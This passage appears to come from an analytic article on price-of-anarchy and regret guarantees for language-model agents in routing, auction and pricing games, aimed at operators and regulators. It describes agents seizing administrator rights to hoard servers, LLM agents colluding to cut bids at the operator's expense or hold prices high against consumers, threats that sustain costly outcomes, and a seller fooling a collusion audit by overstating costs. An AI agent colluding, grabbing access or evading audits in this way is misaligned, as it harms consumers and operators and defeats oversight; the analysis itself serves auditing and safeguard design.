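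The operator also needs a full list of the agents' possible actions. Suppose 100 agents share ten identical servers, and each agent's cost is the number of users on its server. At every equilibrium in which no agent randomises, each server has ten users and the total cost is 1,000, the lowest possible.

Now suppose that one agent obtains administrator rights and can reserve up to nine servers for itself. If it holds k servers, it splits its work among them and its cost is 1/k. It therefore reserves nine, and the other 99 agents have to share the tenth, where each has a cost of 99. The total cost is about 9,800, or 9.8 times the old optimum, although the original game had a price of anarchy of 1.

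Anyone who foresaw the reservations could add them to the list of actions and recalculate the constants. But an agent that can rewrite a payoff rule or alter the logs other agents learn from may have actions that nobody listed. Operators can check for such actions with a security review of each agent's permissions, which they have to repeat whenever the agents gain new tools.

### Whose welfare the bound covers

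People who live beside a busy road are not players in a routing game, so the players' costs exclude the noise and fumes these residents endure. As with the fuel and wear that the navigation agents ignored, this omission means the true loss can be any multiple of the optimum. An operator can check the second condition by comparing the sum of the players' costs with a separate estimate of the costs to everyone affected.

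Outsiders can also lose while the players gain. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had language-model agents bid for shares of a network link. Each agent gets capacity in proportion to its bid and pays its bid to the operator. At any equilibrium, the agents' use of the link is worth at least 3/4 of the best possible total. If two agents each value the whole link at 2, each bids 0.5 at equilibrium, gets half the link and makes a profit of 0.5.

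Agents instructed to maximise their profit in the current round played close to this equilibrium. Another prompt covered ten rounds and included a statement that lower bids would help all the agents, with a suggestion to match low bids and punish high ones. The agents then cut their bids together. If both bid 0.1, each makes a profit of 0.9, and the operator's income falls from 1 to 0.2. Yao and colleagues count only the agents' profits as welfare, so they treat this as an improvement. But each agent still gets half of the link, and its entire gain comes from the operator. Because the prompt was so explicit, the experiment shows that the agents can coordinate this way, but not whether they would do so unprompted.

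Bounds on an outsider's welfare are possible, but they need a different proof. Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Competitive Information Disclosure*, study agents that choose how much to reveal about their own quality to a principal, who then picks the one that looks best. Welfare is the quality of the chosen agent. The price of anarchy is at most 22.19 if the agents' qualities are independent and no agent gains less from being picked when its quality is higher. It is at most 4 if all N agents have the same distribution of quality, they care only about being picked, and the principal picks one. The second proof is short:

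1. At least one agent wins with probability at most 1/N.
2. Suppose it revealed only whether its quality was in the top 2/N of the distribution, where the average quality is E. It would report a top result with probability 2/N, and would then win unless a rival looked at least as good as E.
3. At an equilibrium, this switch cannot raise its chance of winning above 1/N. At least half of the time, some rival must therefore look at least as good as E, so the principal gets at least E/2 on average.
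4. With full information, the principal would get at most the average quality in the top 1/N of the distribution, which is at most 2E.

### Values below zero

Step 4 uses the third condition because the top 2/N of the distribution contains at least as much total quality as the top 1/N only if no quality is negative.

Suppose that each of ten agents has a quality of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. According to the formulas of Banerjee and colleagues, the principal gets 0.526 on average at the symmetric equilibrium and would get 0.651 with full information, a ratio of 1.24. Now suppose that every quality is 0.52 lower, perhaps because each agent does some harm, and that the principal must still pick one agent. The agents care only about being picked, so they behave as before. The principal now gets 0.006 on average and would get 0.131 with full information, so the ratio is about 21.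 If every quality is instead 0.526 lower, the ratio is about 400.

A negative constant in a congestion cost has the same effect, as the three-player game showed. Travel time and money spent can't be negative, but net benefit can be whenever agents can do harm as well as good. An operator should therefore work out the lowest value that each part of the welfare measure can take before relying on a ratio. If the best outcome is worth 1 and the equilibrium is worth −5, the equilibrium can't be described as a share of the optimum, but the difference of 6 still measures the loss. This is one reason to prefer bounds on differences, such as the one by Sourbut and colleagues.

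### Regret of language-model agents

An auditor who knows what each action would have earned can calculate an agent's regret from a log of play. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, gave GPT-4 and other models the record of past losses and asked them to assign a probability to each action. They then tested how often average regret fell from one round to the next, and estimated whether total regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds. GPT-4 passed both tests in most settings, including six standard types of game and 100 random games with three or four players. It sometimes had less regret than standard algorithms.

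GPT-4 did not pass when losses alternated with some noise or depended on its own choices. In one test with two actions, the action GPT-4 gave the higher probability had a loss of 10, and the other had a loss of 0. An agent that puts 80 per cent on one action in every round loses 8 per round on average. One of the two fixed actions would lose at most 5 per round on average, so the agent's average regret is at least 3 however long it plays. An agent can keep its average regret near zero in this test only by staying close to even odds.

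An agent can also pass both tests and still have high regret. For example, an agent whose average regret after t rounds is 0.5 + 1/t would pass, but its average regret would never fall below 0.5. The welfare bound depends on the amount of regret, so an operator should put the measured amount into the formula instead of looking for a downward trend.

The models in that study are now several generations old, and later work has trained models specifically for such tasks. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning brought language models to about the same regret as standard algorithms when they saw only the payoff of the action they chose. The improvement persisted in tasks six times as long, but models trained only on the results of their own choices had less reliable worst-case performance on unfamiliar tasks. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention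 Model* (2026) links training directly on regret to equilibrium guarantees, though only for a very small model. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) reports that models relying on prompts alone still have difficulty with equilibria that require randomising.

The format in which an agent receives its history can greatly affect its behavior. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, had 18 GPT-4o agents choose routes for 40 rounds. In one game, a driver's cost on either of two routes is 210 plus ten times the number of drivers on that route. An even split is both an equilibrium and the optimum, and gives each driver a cost of 300.

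Agents that saw the full conversation from earlier rounds switched routes together. On average, only about 15 per cent of them were on the emptier route, which implies a total cost at least 15 per cent above the optimum. When the agents saw a summary of past rounds instead, about 40 per cent were on the emptier route, which implies a total cost at least 1 per cent above the optimum. Their regret was also four to five times lower.

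A second game added a connecting road. At equilibrium all 18 agents use it, at a cost of 360 each, and the price of anarchy is 1.21. The average number that actually used it ranged from 4.7 to 17.7, depending only on the format of the history the agents were given. They came closest to equilibrium when that history was a summary of only their own choices and how much better they could have done. The same model can therefore satisfy the low-regret condition in one deployment and violate it in another, so testing the model alone doesn't show whether a given deployment will satisfy it.

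### Agents that respond to past moves

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives conditions under which reasoning agents eventually play a Nash equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game. The usual price of anarchy bounds don't necessarily apply to that equilibrium, because they cover equilibria of a single round. In a repeated game, agents can reward and punish one another for past moves, which creates many more equilibria.

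In tit-for-tat, a player cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. If two such players meet in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, they always cooperate, and each has a cost of 1 per round. Against the opponent's recorded moves, always defecting would have given a cost of 0 per round, so each player has an average regret of 1 that never shrinks. But this calculation ignores how the opponent would respond. A player who defected every time would have a cost of 5 in every round after the first.

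*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of regret that accounts for such responses. Two tit-for-tat players have little regret by this measure. In the paper's version of the game, each earns 0.6 per round, compared with 0.2 for players who minimise ordinary regret. The price of anarchy bound doesn't apply to tit-for-tat players, but here they do better than at the single-round equilibrium.

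Threats can also sustain outcomes far worse than the bound. Suppose ten agents each have their own server but can also occupy all ten. Each agent's cost for using a server equals the number of agents using it. In a single round, every agent uses only its own server, because occupying the others would add to its cost. The total cost is 10, and the price of anarchy is 1.

Now suppose the agents take turns, two at a time, occupying all the servers, and that if anyone misses a turn, everyone will occupy every server forever. An agent's cost is 28 when it is its turn and 3 otherwise, averaging 8. Missing a turn would lower its cost by 26 in that round but raise it to at least 10 in every later round. If the agents are patient and believe the threat, they all comply, and the total cost is eight times the optimum. A test of ordinary regret would detect this arrangement, because each agent would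 have had an average cost of only 2.8 if it had always used just its own server.

### High prices without a loss of total welfare

Language-model sellers can sustain high prices in a similar way. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies markets in which sellers offer identical goods and the cheapest seller gets all the customers. At the equilibrium of a single round, prices are close to cost. Most standard learning algorithms settled at those prices, but two copies of the UCB algorithm kept prices near the maximum.

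The results for language models depended on how they were deployed. Agents that saw the full record of both sellers' prices and set a new price every period kept prices high, and consumers received 15 per cent of the gains from trade. Agents that received summaries without their rival's prices, and changed their price every 25 or 50 periods, left consumers with 95 per cent. In a separate market with differentiated goods, hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history each roughly halved the price increase. Asking for a probability distribution instead of a single price made little difference.

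In the market for identical goods, every customer buys, so total welfare is the same at any price. A price of anarchy measured on total welfare would be 1 whether consumers got 15 or 95 per cent of that welfare.

The agents that charge high prices also have high regret. If two sellers with no costs each charge 10 and split 100 customers, each earns 500. Either could have earned 999 by charging 9.99 throughout, so each has an average regret of 499. The agents often wrote in their plans that they avoided undercutting because they expected the rival to lower its prices in response.

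However, low regret would not guarantee low prices. Suppose that customers will pay up to 1, costs are zero, and two sellers always charge the same price. That price varies randomly between 0.37 and 1, and it is above any given q in that range with probability 0.37/q. The average price is 0.74, so each seller earns 0.37 on average. A seller who always charged q would win all the customers whenever the other seller's price was above q, and would also earn q × 0.37/q = 0.37 on average. Neither seller therefore has any regret, yet customers pay on average about three quarters of the highest price they would accept.

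Swap regret exposes the problem, because at each price a seller charges, it could nearly double its profit by charging slightly less. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposed that regulators test sellers' records for this stricter kind of regret. The follow-up, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025), shows that one seller can lead a common type of learning algorithm into high prices while both sellers' ordinary regret tends to zero.

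Their audit needs only the seller's data, but it measures regret in one run, so the same algorithm could behave differently against another rival. A seller may also pass by appearing to have higher costs than it has. At a common price of 0.74, a seller with no costs would gain about 0.37 by undercutting slightly. If the auditor believes the seller's cost is 0.70, the apparent gain is only 0.02.

### How the loss falls on different people

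A bound on total cost does not protect any particular person. If each of 100 people has a cost of 1 at the optimum, a ratio of 2 allows one person's cost to rise to 101 while everyone else's stays the same.

Inequality can be large even at a ratio of 1. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) models passengers who travel to the centre of Amsterdam by metro, half from the west and half from the east. Cost combines travel time and crowding. The table shows three versions of the network.

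| Network | Price of anarchy | Average cost, west | Average cost, east | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the North–South line | 1.0 | 62.0 | 35.0 | 27.00 |
| With the North–South line | 1.0 | 43.6 | 29.9 | 13.75 |
| With a possible West–Amstel line | 1.0 | 35.5 | 31.0 | 4.52 |

The ratio is the same on all three networks because it compares each equilibrium with the best outcome on the same network. On the first network, western passengers have only one route, which is long.

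Differences in learning speed can add to the inequality. Michailidis and colleagues simulated passengers who learned by trial and error. With the North–South line in place, when eastern passengers learned faster than western ones, western passengers ended up with higher costs than at equilibrium, although total cost was still optimal. People with slower or cheaper AI agents could be at a similar disadvantage.

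One remedy is to give some people's costs more weight in the social cost. If no one's cost counts more than w times as much as anyone else's, a bound of B for the ordinary total implies a bound of wB for the weighted total. For example, if western passengers' costs counted twice, the metro's ratio of 1 would guarantee a weighted ratio of at most 2. A planner can also report each group's average cost alongside the total.

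### Worst cases and typical cases

Agents usually do much better than the bound. In the 18,000 random covering problems described earlier, where the guarantee is half of the optimum, Wesley and Brown also simulated agents taking turns to play their best response, in every possible order. The worst order achieved 96.1 per cent of the optimum on average, and the average order 98.5 per cent. Picking an equilibrium at random would have achieved 98.1 per cent, so best responses lead to slightly better equilibria than chance.

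The sample suggests that at most about one in 6,000 problems generated the same way would have an equilibrium below the 51.5 per cent reported earlier. But the problems were small, with at most nine resources, and their values and options were random. Real tasks may have a structure that makes bad equilibria more common.

Results were also less reliable when some agents could not see others. Wesley and Brown removed observation links from the same problems to create about 270,000 variants. In 3.9 per cent of these, the agents reached half of the optimum or less, or had no equilibrium. An average from simulations helps predict ordinary performance only if the deployment resembles the simulations. The worst-case bound does not depend on how often each kind of problem occurs.

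### Harm that nobody can reverse

A constant-factor increase in delay may be acceptable. If the best possible commute takes 30 minutes on average, a ratio of 4/3 means 40 minutes. Commuters can plan for the extra ten minutes, the city can introduce a toll later, and a day of heavy traffic does no lasting damage to the roads.

Suppose instead that the social cost is the yearly probability of an accident that permanently destroys a city's water supply, and that the best arrangement has a risk of 1 per cent. A ratio of 5/2 allows a risk of 2.5 per cent. At that risk, the chance of avoiding the accident for 30 years is 47 per cent, compared with 74 per cent under the best arrangement.

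The guarantee is even weaker when the social cost combines rare harms with everyday ones. If the lowest possible total is $10 million a year, almost all of it from delay, a bound of 5/2 allows another $15 million of any kind of cost, which could be more delay or a fatal accident. An operator who cannot accept such an accident needs a separate safeguard, such as blocking the actions that could cause it.

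Low regret offers little protection against rare disasters, because it is an average over many rounds. One disaster in 10,000 rounds may barely change the average, and an agent that learns by trial and error may have to cause a disaster before it learns to avoid one. If the disaster also changes what the agents can do afterwards, they are no longer playing the game the bound was calculated for.
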